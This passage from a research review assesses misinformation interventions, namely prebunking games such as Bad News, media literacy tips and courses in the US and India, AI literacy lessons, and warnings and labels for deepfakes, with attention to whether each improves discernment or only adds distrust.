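Distrust rose significantly in seven of the eight rows and discernment in three. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the choice of test posts explains two of those three. In the 2018 survey, the true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players rated these 6.10 out of 7 before the game, and a game was unlikely to make them doubt such familiar facts. Growing distrust could therefore lower only the ratings of the fakes, which looks the same as better discernment. In the comparison of *Go Viral!* with *Tetris*, discernment improved only a week later, in a test with easier posts, and *Tetris* players improved as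 well. The third gain, in the *Go Viral!* online survey, was tiny.

In the pooled experiments, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players of the two games and by 0.09 in the control groups, and the difference of 0.08 was not significant. Distrust rose by 0.57 among players and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference.

The paper's title states its conclusion more firmly than these numbers justify. The implied margin of error on the difference in discernment is about 0.3 standard deviations either way, because there were only five control groups, most of them small. So the re-analysis rules out a large gain over *Tetris*, but not a modest one.

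### New experiments with more true posts

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the comparison with *Tetris*. They tested 353 participants in total and used eight true posts instead of three. Playing *Bad News* lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true posts by 0.51. The area under the curve, which measures how well players distinguish true posts from false ones, did not change. Belief fell more for posts the students had initially thought true than for posts they were unsure about, though high ratings also have more room to fall.

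This evidence is useful because none of the researchers had helped make the game or written the 2023 critique, but it isn't conclusive. Graham and colleagues calculate that if the game had lowered belief in false posts only, they would have had about a 50% chance of detecting that effect by comparing average ratings. Three quarters of their posts were false, which might by itself teach people to be suspicious, although *Tetris* players saw the same mix and became only slightly more suspicious.

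The best result for *Bad News* came from India, where Iyengar and colleagues tested it on 1,002 people. In their data, discernment rose by 0.45 standard deviations, even with ROC analysis. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discernment, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and distrust did not change significantly either.

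The swap doesn't settle what happened in the original study. If the later headlines were easier, participants in the new study who saw them in the original order should also have improved, but they did not. The headlines were several years old by then, and each test contained only two true ones. The new study also had too few participants to detect a gain much below 0.30 standard deviations.

Seabrooke and colleagues also tabulate later experiments by Leder and others, including both of the game's original researchers. In the largest, with 2,558 participants, people who played *Bad News* without any extra training became 0.35 standard deviations more distrustful, and their discernment did not improve (−0.05, not significant). This is important evidence because the researchers had every reason to hope for the opposite result.

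### The reply and the wider analyses

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They report that both games and videos consistently improved discernment without making people more distrustful. Like the critics, they used signal detection theory, but within a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates both the effect in each experiment and how much effects vary between experiments. It also pulls noisy results from small experiments towards the average. This suits the field because many experiments are small and participants often rate only a few true items.

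A preprint reaches the opposite conclusion from a pool of similar size. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines individual data from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. It is a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that no experiment tested side by side, for instance through shared control groups. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to judge information false but did not improve their discernment. Accuracy prompts, which remind people to consider whether something is true, had no significant effect on either. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without increasing distrust. This suggests that some people can already judge information better than they do but don't make the effort, so they may not need another lesson in manipulation techniques.

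A third large analysis could help decide between the two. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, are re-analyzing individual data from many research groups' studies. Their interim results, presented in June 2025, covered 13 experiments, none of them on a game. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions improve discernment or only make people more skeptical. Their preregistered plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), requires them to publish the list of studies before analyzing them, so they can't choose studies to suit a conclusion. They will also convert every scale to "accurate" or "not accurate" and drop answers at the midpoint, which will remove many ratings of posts that people were unsure about.

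### Why the analyses disagree

Part of the older disagreement comes from how researchers scored the outcome. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022), Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden compared average ratings and reported that *Bad News* significantly improved discernment in two experiments. Seabrooke and colleagues list ROC results for the same experiments. In one, with 1,216 players, discernment rose by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations and distrust by 0.37. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on the measure. But this can't explain why Simchon and colleagues disagree with the preprint, since both separate discernment from distrust.

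That leaves the choice of studies and test items. The 2023 re-analysis covered two games, Simchon and colleagues added videos, and the preprint covers a much wider range of prebunking, including an exercise in writing letters to one's elders. According to the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, all 33 experiments in the reply came from the research group's own studies. Van der Linden, who helped create *Bad News*, co-wrote the reply.

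Stafford thinks highly of the analysis, which was preregistered and has open data and code. But he worries that experiments from one group may share a flaw that pooling them would not remove, such as test posts with clear but unrealistic signs of being false. The invented posts in the laboratory tests of the videos are an example of how this could happen, because people who have just learned a technique should find them easier to sort than real news, where a true report may be emotional and a false one dry. If the 33 experiments relied heavily on posts like these, Simchon and colleagues' conclusions about their data and the critics' claims about news could both be correct.

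In the supplement to one experiment, Maertens (2020) reports that ratings of real news fell by 0.41 points among the 58 people who played *Bad News*, but calls that score unreliable because it rests on so few true items. That is fair, but the same weakness affects results that favor the game. The critics also have a stake in the outcome. Higham and Modirrousta-Galian, who wrote the 2023 critique and, with Seabrooke, the Indian follow-up, have developed a rival method of training.

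### What players probably learn

The evidence favors the critics on *Bad News* as people normally play it (moderate confidence). Right after the game, players are more distrustful of posts in general and at best slightly better at telling true from fake, probably by less than 0.2 standard deviations. This conclusion rests mainly on the independent Canadian experiments and the results from the game's own researchers. It does not extend to all inoculation, and the reply by Simchon and colleagues is a good reason not to hold it more firmly. A small real gain in discernment would fit most of the data on both sides, so they conflict more sharply over whether players become more distrustful in general.

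The added distrust is a drawback because people already err toward distrust. In an earlier meta-analysis, Pfänder and Altay found that people made more errors on true news than on false news in 203 of 303 comparisons. But the added distrust may be temporary, like the benefit. In one of the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analyzed, it had disappeared after nine weeks.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game might not improve discernment. It trains people to spot fakes but gives them hardly any practice in recognizing true news. The manipulation techniques it teaches also appear in honest journalism, since reputable newspapers can be polarizing. And people may judge news mostly by intuition, which explicit rules do little to improve.

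The lack of practice with true news is easy to fix. In the experiment by Leder and colleagues, some participants did feedback exercises after playing *Bad News*. Their distrust rose by 0.16 standard deviations, less than half as much as with the game alone, and their discernment rose by a barely measurable 0.06. In another of the group's experiments, discernment rose by 0.19 and distrust fell slightly. Feedback therefore seems better at limiting distrust than at improving discernment.

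People may also be able to learn the techniques without playing the manipulator. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. In the main condition, participants read about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, practised identifying them, and were reminded that a persuasive message isn't necessarily false. They then rated true claims and false ones that GPT-4o, an AI model, had written, so the experiment is directly relevant to AI-generated misinformation.

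The average gain in discernment was not significant on the main measure. On a secondary measure, the area under the curve, discernment rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was barely significant. The benefit was clearer for claims on unfamiliar topics. Belief in true claims was nearly the same in all five conditions, even among people who had learned the strategies without the reminder. So learning about manipulation doesn't always make people distrust true claims. But this doesn't show that the role-playing in *Bad News* causes the distrust, because the two lessons and their test items differ in many other ways.

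### Whether players become better manipulators

The studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* described here measured how people rate posts, not whether playing makes anyone better at manipulating others. *Bad News* keeps a score, but it counts fictional followers and would be a poor measure of a player's ability to deceive real people.

The game seems unlikely to help would-be manipulators much. Players choose between ready-made options, so they get no practice in writing, and propagandists have used all six techniques for years. Anyone who wants a polarizing post can also ask a language model for one. However, the game rewards players for gaining followers without losing credibility and teaches them not to make their lies too blatant, which is practical advice of a kind the videos don't give.

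A fairly simple experiment could settle the question. Researchers could randomly assign people to play *Bad News* or *Tetris*, ask everyone to write a misleading post about a harmless invented subject, and show the posts to strangers. If strangers believed the *Bad News* players' posts more often, the game would have taught some skill in deception. Repeating the task with a language model's help would show whether that skill still matters when people write with AI.

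## Media literacy lessons in the United States and India

Media literacy is the ability to judge what one reads, watches and hears. Media literacy lessons overlap with prebunking, but they spend less time on manipulators' techniques and more on ways to check information, such as finding out who published a story or where a picture first appeared. Such advice is of little use to a manipulator. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) note in *Countering Misinformation Early* that governments from Finland to New Jersey have put media literacy into school curricula, while researchers have mostly tested tips, reminders and videos that take a few minutes.

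### Facebook's tips for spotting false news

In April 2017 Facebook placed a list of ten tips at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be skeptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested the tips in three surveys, one in the United States just after the 2018 midterm elections and two in India around the 2019 general election. The researchers showed the tips to a random part of each sample, then asked everyone to rate real headlines from mainstream outlets and headlines that fact-checkers had found false.

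In a nationally representative sample of 4,907 Americans, the tips lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.20 points on a 4-point scale and ratings of mainstream ones by 0.05. The gap between the two grew by 26.5%, a small absolute change because the gap was only about 0.55 points to begin with. An online sample of 3,273 mostly well-educated Indians read six similar tips, and their ratings fell by 0.13 points for false headlines and 0.07 for mainstream ones.

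These are average ratings, a measure that Higham and colleagues distrust. Guess and colleagues also report the share of headlines that people rated as accurate, which is enough to roughly calculate discernment (d′) and the cut-off (c).

| | US, no tips | US, tips | India online, no tips | India online, tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines believed | 32% | 24% | 49% | 44% |
| Mainstream headlines believed | 57% | 55% | 63% | 60% |
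| d′ (discernment) | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| c (lower means more distrust) | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The American gain in discernment remains when the measure changes, although distrust also grew. The Indian gain is so small that rounding in the percentages could account for it. This fits with the tips mainly reducing Americans' belief in headlines they already found implausible, while making Indians more skeptical of headlines in general.

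Guess and colleagues also estimated how the tips would affect people reading a typical American mix of news, which comes mostly from prominent outlets. Using records of what some participants read online, they calculated that readers would judge 64.6% of stories correctly with the tips and 62.9% without. So the added distrust probably doesn't outweigh the benefit, but the benefit is small.

About three weeks later, the gain in discernment had shrunk from 0.15 points to 0.05 in the United States and was no longer detectable in India. The American browsing records showed no measurable change in visits to false news sites, mainstream sites or fact-checkers.

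The third survey sampled 3,744 people in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, with interviewers reading the tips and headlines aloud. The tips had no significant effect on belief in either kind of headline. Only 6% of these participants had a college degree and 11% used WhatsApp, compared with 76% and 90% of the online sample. Advice about judging online headlines may mean little to people who rarely see them. However, the change in discernment did not differ significantly between the two Indian samples, so it is not certain that the tips affected them differently.

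### An hour at home

A teacher might help people who are new to the internet more than a list of tips would. Badrinathan (2021) tested this in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* during the same election, with 1,224 adults in Gaya, a city in Bihar, India's poorest state. All of them had a phone with WhatsApp.

In the home visits described in Badrinathan (2020), the working-paper version, interviewers showed people how to trace a picture with a reverse image search and use a fact-checking website. They then explained why four viral political stories were false and left a flyer with six more tips. A control group heard about plastic pollution instead.

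Right after the lesson, fewer than 5% of people still believed the stories the interviewer had debunked. Two weeks later, interviewers returned with 12 other false stories and two true ones. The lesson had not significantly improved people's ability to identify the false stories.

The average combines different results for supporters of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and everyone else. Among six false stories that favored the BJP, the lesson led non-supporters to identify 0.28 more as false, but BJP supporters to identify 0.14 fewer. Badrinathan attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which people protect beliefs that matter to their group. The lesson corrected political stories in the middle of an election. But such backfire effects are rare in American research, and this one appeared only for stories favoring the BJP, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

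The null result also has more ordinary explanations. Participants correctly rejected an average of 9.91 of the 12 false stories, which left little room for improvement. The study did not record whether anyone used the image search or the website after the interviewer left. It also included only two true stories, too few to show much about whether the lesson increased general distrust.

### Fourteen weeks in village libraries

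Badrinathan then joined a much larger trial in the same state. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues enrolled 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages and randomly assigned each village to a media literacy course or a course in conversational English. Both consisted of four 90-minute classes over about 14 weeks, with homework in between. The media literacy course covered:

- what misinformation is and what harm it does, with local examples such as rumors about vaccines
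- biases in people's thinking and in the news media
- how to judge sources, verify claims and decide what to share
- why vaccines matter, and how to talk to relatives who spread misinformation, which pupils practised by playing parent and child

In the weeks after the last class, the researchers asked pupils to rate four true and four false health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Pupils in the media literacy villages were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true claims from false ones. They were also less hesitant about vaccines and less inclined to use traditional healers or home remedies for serious illnesses. Overall, their health preferences shifted by 0.21 standard deviations. These are stated preferences, as the researchers wanted to track actual vaccinations but could not get the data.

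About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils. Those who had taken the course were still 0.26 standard deviations better at judging health claims than those who had not. They were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories from the 2024 election, which the course had not covered. The researchers also questioned one parent or guardian in each household, and those whose children had taken the course were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health claims. These adults may have learned from the homework and take-home summaries.

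Nearly everyone already believed the true claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, so the immediate results have the same weakness as the 2018 survey of *Bad News* players. Belief in those claims still dipped slightly. The later political test is better evidence because its stories were new. Belief in the false stories fell by 0.31 standard deviations, and belief in the true ones fell by a negligible 0.01.

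Pupils in the Bihar course did no better than the control group on questions about the biases they had studied. Short videos had the opposite pattern of results, improving recognition more than judgment. An evaluator who tested only recognition would have concluded that the Bihar course had failed.

The course changed pupils' actions less than their judgment. It had no overall effect on whether they chose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine in a lottery, or volunteered to help correct misinformation in their community. Boys became more willing to do these things but girls did not, perhaps because village norms make it harder for girls to speak up in public.

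### When people also doubt the truth

Most publicity about manipulation reaches people through news rather than courses. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) compared news coverage of misinformation with fact-checks and literacy tips. The 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated their belief in three true and two false statements on a 4-point scale. The researchers tested a standard version of each kind of post and one they had redesigned to cause less distrust. The table shows the changes in belief among Americans, in points, compared with a control group.

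| Posts | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself (redesigned) | −0.37 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news (redesigned) | not significant | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| News coverage noting that misinformation is not widespread (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 |

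Ordinary news coverage lowered belief in true statements almost as much as in false ones, and in Poland it made people worse at telling the two apart. Adding a statement that misinformation is not widespread did not prevent the distrust, although more than a third of participants failed a check of whether they had noticed what the posts they saw were about. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a significant effect. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, all effects, including the harmful ones, had disappeared after a week.

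The standard tips were the only one of the six treatments that did not significantly increase distrust in either the United States or Poland. They did not significantly improve discernment either, which seems to contradict the earlier American result. But their effect on belief in false statements (−0.14) is close to what Guess and colleagues found (−0.20). With fewer than 300 Americans per group, Hoes and colleagues could easily have missed a modest gain. They disclosed in an *Author Correction* (2024) that Meta, Facebook's parent company, funded the research.

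Whether a lesson makes people more distrustful also depends on the lesson and its subject. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News Among U.S. Adults* reports that tips about cancer news made American adults more skeptical of accurate and inaccurate stories alike. By contrast, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports on a Hungarian trial in which belief in fake political news was still 0.27 standard deviations lower after four weeks, while belief in real news was unchanged. Like the last class in Bihar, that lesson treated learners as people who can help their families. Preparing to explain something to a relative may encourage people to think about how to recognize reliable information, and not only about what to reject.

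### Lessons about generative AI

The Bihar course covered rumors and doctored images, not chatbots. There is much less evidence on school lessons about generative AI. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluates one-off workshops at three government schools in New South Wales. It surveyed 205 pupils beforehand and 163 afterwards, asking how much they knew about AI and how confident they felt using it. Such answers are a poor guide to how well pupils resist manipulation. In a Swedish trial of lessons about misinformation, *Investigating the Long-Term Impact of Misinformation Interventions in Upper Secondary Education*, pupils' confidence in their ability to evaluate news did not predict how well they evaluated it.

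Early signs suggest that a short workshop on how language models work and fail can make teenagers question a chatbot's answers more carefully. This is worth teaching, but it protects pupils only against a chatbot's unintentional errors, not against persuasion that uses selectively presented facts.

A stronger trial ended in August 2026. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's register of randomized trials, it involved 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to different ways of learning to evaluate advice from generative AI, including step-by-step support that they gradually withdrew. They wanted to know whether students would still apply the procedure once the support ended. The same question matters for publicity, because readers will have no one to help them when they encounter a manipulative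 message. The entry does not contain results.

Researchers have done more work on training people to spot AI-generated images, which can also increase distrust. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) notes that such training can help people tell real images from generated ones, but often makes them more skeptical of real images too.

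### Dose, trust and prior knowledge

Six hours of teaching worked in one Bihar trial and one hour didn't in the other, but course length may not explain the difference, because the trials also differed in the learners' ages, the subject, the teachers and the political moment. Amar and colleagues did not vary the length of their course. They report that pupils who attended only one class showed no benefit and that most outcomes improved only after three classes, but they warn that pupils who kept coming probably differed from those who dropped out.

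The Swedish trial had a similar result. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that 459 upper secondary pupils had one of three kinds of lesson, including playing *Bad News* in pairs. None had a significant long-term effect. Repetition is a plausible reason for the difference from Bihar, where each class reviewed earlier material, since the experiments on short videos found that practice slows forgetting.

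Trust in the teacher probably helped too, but no one has measured how much. A state agency called Jeevika offered the Bihar course, its local staff reminded families about classes, and pupils who finished received a government certificate. Over 95% of the parents surveyed would enroll their children again, and more than a quarter of those mentioned their trust in Jeevika. However, Jeevika also offered the English course, so trust in it cannot by itself explain why the media literacy group did better. A bigger concern is that some of the effect may come from unusually good teachers. The media literacy teachers were 50 people selected from 400 applicants, among them journalists and fact-checkers, while a different consultant recruited the English teachers.

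The researchers also kept politics out of the course because they were working with the government. Politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach pupils to see through it, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A government that uses AI to persuade its own citizens would have the same reason to leave AI persuasion out of the curriculum.

Learners need enough background to use the advice, which many of the rural participants in Uttar Pradesh may have lacked, but they also need to have something left to learn. In Bihar, 55% of pupils in the control group believed that exorcism can cure snakebites, so there was much room for improvement, whereas the adults in Gaya already rejected most of the false stories. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, the earlier meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, participants from 40 countries rated true news as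 much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. Many of them probably know much less about how chatbots persuade, so a lesson on that could teach them more than another lesson on fake news.

### What a lesson costs

Amar and colleagues estimate that their course costs $4.84 per pupil in India. If each pupil passes the benefit on to one parent, the cost falls to about $2.42 per person. The YouTube ads about manipulation techniques cost about five cents a view, so the $4.84 million needed to teach a million pupils would buy nearly 97 million views.

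A news report is even cheaper. A hypothetical article that costs $2,000 to produce and reaches 200,000 readers costs one cent per reader. But cost per reader is a poor basis for comparison when the effects differ so much. The coverage that Hoes and colleagues tested made Americans doubt true and false statements about equally, and the effect was gone a week later. The Bihar course improved discernment for at least four months. News is the better choice when people need one specific fact quickly, such as that someone is using a cloned voice to call pensioners in their town this week, because a 14-week course would come too late.

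The course could cost less than a dollar per pupil, excluding start-up expenses such as writing the curriculum, if public school teachers taught it. The trial did not test that version, because the researchers hired their own teachers to avoid relying on those in Bihar's public schools, who are often overworked or absent.

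## Warnings about deepfakes and the loss of belief in real video

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording in which AI makes a person appear to do or say something they never did. Probably the best-known public warning about deepfakes is a deepfake that the news site BuzzFeed published in April 2018. In it, a fake Barack Obama, sitting in what looks like the Oval Office, calls Donald Trump a crude name. After about half a minute the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice while the fake Obama copies his expressions, and the video ends with the warning.

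Millions of people have watched the video. It resembles an inoculation because viewers see a fairly harmless fake and then learn who is behind it. It shows that deepfakes exist and how convincing they can be, but gives no instructions for making one.

### The Obama video with and without its ending

In a study published in 2020, political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested the video on 2,005 British adults. Each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random: a 4-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that ended with it, or the full 70 seconds with Peele's reveal. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

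The reveal made people less uncertain. Of those who saw the full video, 27.5% answered "I don't know", compared with 35.1% for the 4-second clip and 36.9% for the 26-second one. But the reveal did not reduce the share of viewers who were deceived. About one in six answered "yes" whichever version they saw, including 16.9% of those who had watched Peele explain the trick.

People who were uncertain also trusted news on social media less, so Vaccari and Chadwick conclude that deepfakes can lower trust by making people uncertain. They estimate a tiny effect, about 0.015 points on a 4-point scale. Their estimate also depends on the assumption that uncertainty caused the lower trust, and the experiment could not assign uncertainty at random.

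The comparison shows that the full video is better than a clip without the explanation. Every participant saw some version of the video, so the comparison can't show whether the full video is better than no video. No participant had to judge a real video either, which is where a warning could do harm.

### A warning above a real video

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) included real videos in both of their experiments, which they ran online with American adults in 2020. For the first, with 1,396 participants, they hired an actor to play a fictional politician who promised a law making doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The researchers also used face-swapping software to make a deepfake of the same speech.

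Each participant watched either the real or the faked speech. Half saw a warning above the video that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not indicate whether this video was fake. At the end of the survey, participants rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the faked speech, from −0.4 to 0.1, and by 0.73 points for the real speech.

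The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, promises to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers analyzed only the 1,925 participants who knew that Romney was a Republican, since the clip would surprise them. The same warning raised their average rating by 0.26 points. The table shows how many people thought each video was a deepfake.

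| | Disagreed that it was fake | Neither | Agreed that it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked speech, no warning | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Faked speech, warning | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Genuine Romney clip, no warning | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Genuine Romney clip, warning | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

The warning therefore led about as many extra people to call the genuine Romney clip fake as to call the faked speech fake. These rows come from different experiments with different speakers, so the first experiment is a fairer test of discernment, because its real and faked speeches had the same script. There, the warning raised suspicion slightly more for the real speech than for the faked one, the reverse of what better discernment would produce, though the difference was not significant. Participants could not tell the two apart without the warning either. In signal detection terms,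 the warning moved the cut-off for calling a speech fake, as *Bad News* moved the cut-off for most of its players, while discernment stayed near zero.

The warning also made participants 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, although they had just watched him do so.

One weakness of the design is that the warning appeared directly above the video. People usually assume that such a notice is there for a reason, so some may have taken it as a hint that this video was fake. A news report about deepfakes that someone read last month gives no such hint, and would probably have less effect on how they judge any single video. But real audiences hear the warning many times. When Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites in 2021, they found 11,700 results about deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat"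 or "danger".

The faked speech was also so similar to the real one that knowing about deepfakes could hardly have helped viewers tell them apart. Viewers who couldn't tell the difference could only decide how much to trust both, and because political deepfakes were rare in 2020, trusting such videos less was usually a mistake.

### Teaching people what to look for

A general warning about deepfakes gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't help them decide which videos to suspect. Instruction might do better. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025) tested two kinds in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*. Zhang explains in an article republished by the Conway Daily Sun that a third of participants read a text about the threat of deepfakes and their typical features, a third played a game in which they had to identify deepfakes, and a third got no instruction. Everyone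 then watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or Donald Trump opposing them.

Both the text and the game made people find the deepfake less credible and more inclined to debunk deepfakes and look for more information. The text worked as well as the game, although the researchers had expected the game to do better. They do not yet know how long the benefits last. Deepfakes that contradicted viewers' position on abortion also increased agreement with the false content, so a fake may sometimes persuade people who have good reason to resist it.

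Zhang, in *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, describes the result as a better ability to spot fakes. But participants saw no real videos, so the study can't distinguish that ability from general distrust. If Ternovski and colleagues had shown only their faked speech, they too could have reported that a warning helped people spot deepfakes.

The two studies used different lessons and different tests, so they don't contradict each other. Teaching people to spot deepfakes may well work better than alarming them. Ternovski and colleagues cite experiments by Barari and others and by Groh and others in which some kinds of training made people somewhat better at telling deepfakes from real videos. In Barari and others' work, the benefit depended on people's digital skills, political knowledge and partisanship, and on the deepfake itself. Groh and others found that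 practice alone did not help over ten trials.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* shows that people who are warned about a deepfake can flag real videos as fake. Participants were told that at least one of the five videos they were about to see was a deepfake, and exactly one was. Only 21.6% flagged only that video, while nearly half flagged more than one.

Some participants evidently noticed something, although the overall success rate of 21.6% is close to the 20% expected from flagging one video at random. Only a little over half of the participants flagged one video or none, and about two in five of those were right. The phrase "at least one" probably encouraged people to flag several.

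Someone who knows where a video came from can label it for viewers who can't judge it by eye. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) used a series of Biden clips, each labelled as real or fake. In one fake, Biden says he wants to get rid of all fossil fuels by the end of his presidency. In the matching real clip, he announces a commitment to cut emissions by 50 to 52% by the end of the decade.

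Afterwards, participants had to remember which statements came from which kind of video. According to a summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, they correctly identified 93.8% of the fake statements and 84.2% of the real ones. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5 (excellent discernment) and a c of about −0.27 (a mild lean towards calling things fake). The test measured memory for labels rather than skill at detection, so it provides little evidence about unlabelled videos. But it shows that people given specific information can still believe most of what is real.

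### Fakes that people know to be fake

Even a correct label helps only if people disregard a video once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that many do not. They made a one-minute video, made to look secretly filmed in a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. One version was real footage of an actor, and another was a deepfake with a different actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

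Before watching the video, some participants read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged" as a deepfake, even if it was real. The table shows the percentage of people in the main experiment who judged Carter guilty because of the video. In the control group, it was 10.4%.

| | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
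|---|---|---|---|
| Faked video | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The specific warning cut the deepfake's influence by almost half, but people who received it were still more than four times as likely as the control group to use the video as evidence of guilt. Disbelief in the warning doesn't fully explain this. Across this experiment and two similar ones, 129 people received a warning, watched a deepfake and said they thought it was fake, yet 64 of them still judged the person guilty because of what the video showed.

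The generic warning also reduced the influence of both the real video and the deepfake. The drop was larger for the deepfake, which would be a gain in discernment if the difference were reliable. But each group had only about 40 people, and the warnings' effects on ratings of guilt did not differ significantly between the two videos. Unlike in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments, the generic warning did not make people more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. It seems to have made them more hesitant to rely on the video, whether or not they thought it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such small groups.

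People may have relied on a video they knew to be fake for a less worrying reason. Carter does not exist, and participants had almost no other information about him. Some may have judged him as they would a film character, whom viewers consider guilty even though they know the crime is invented. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, though nothing in the participants' written explanations pointed to it.

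An experiment using deepfakes of real politicians avoids the problem. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Hameleers and colleagues followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for a week in 2021. Some of the Americans saw a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appeared to sympathize with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Some of the Dutch participants saw one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, appeared to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

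Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially politicians they had previously supported. A fact-check straight after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. General tips on media literacy, which some participants read beforehand, had almost no effect. The damage to reputations had largely faded by the end of the week. Reputations might not have time to recover if a campaign released a new fake every few days.

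These results matter for laws that rely on labels, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 7,579 Americans, using misleading AI-generated images that had circulated on social media. Labels lowered belief in what the images implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A label that only identified an image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or like it.

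The wording of the label made some difference. In the second experiment, a label that said the image was "generated using artificial intelligence" and warned that it could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. But every image in both experiments was misleading, so the results do not show how labels affect trust in harmless AI images or in unlabeled real photographs.

Giving viewers extra reasons to doubt the person in a fake does not seem to help either. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, the fake showed an alleged witness accusing someone of a crime. Discrediting the witness did not make a specific warning more effective.

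### Alarmist and balanced coverage

Most people hear about deepfakes from news reports rather than labels, and journalists can choose how threatening to make deepfakes sound. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested how that choice affects readers. In May 2022, they randomly assigned 1,790 American adults to read an alarmist article about disinformation, a balanced one, or nothing. Both articles cited the same studies of disinformation's dangers in almost the same words, but the balanced one added research showing that online disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects.

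People who read neither article already rated made-up news as a serious problem, at 5.6 on a 7-point scale. The alarmist article raised this by 0.17 points and the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The alarmist article also lowered satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points and added 0.19 points to support for restricting false information online, even if that limits free expression. The balanced article changed neither. Neither article affected people's support for democracy as a system, for open debate or for accepting election results.

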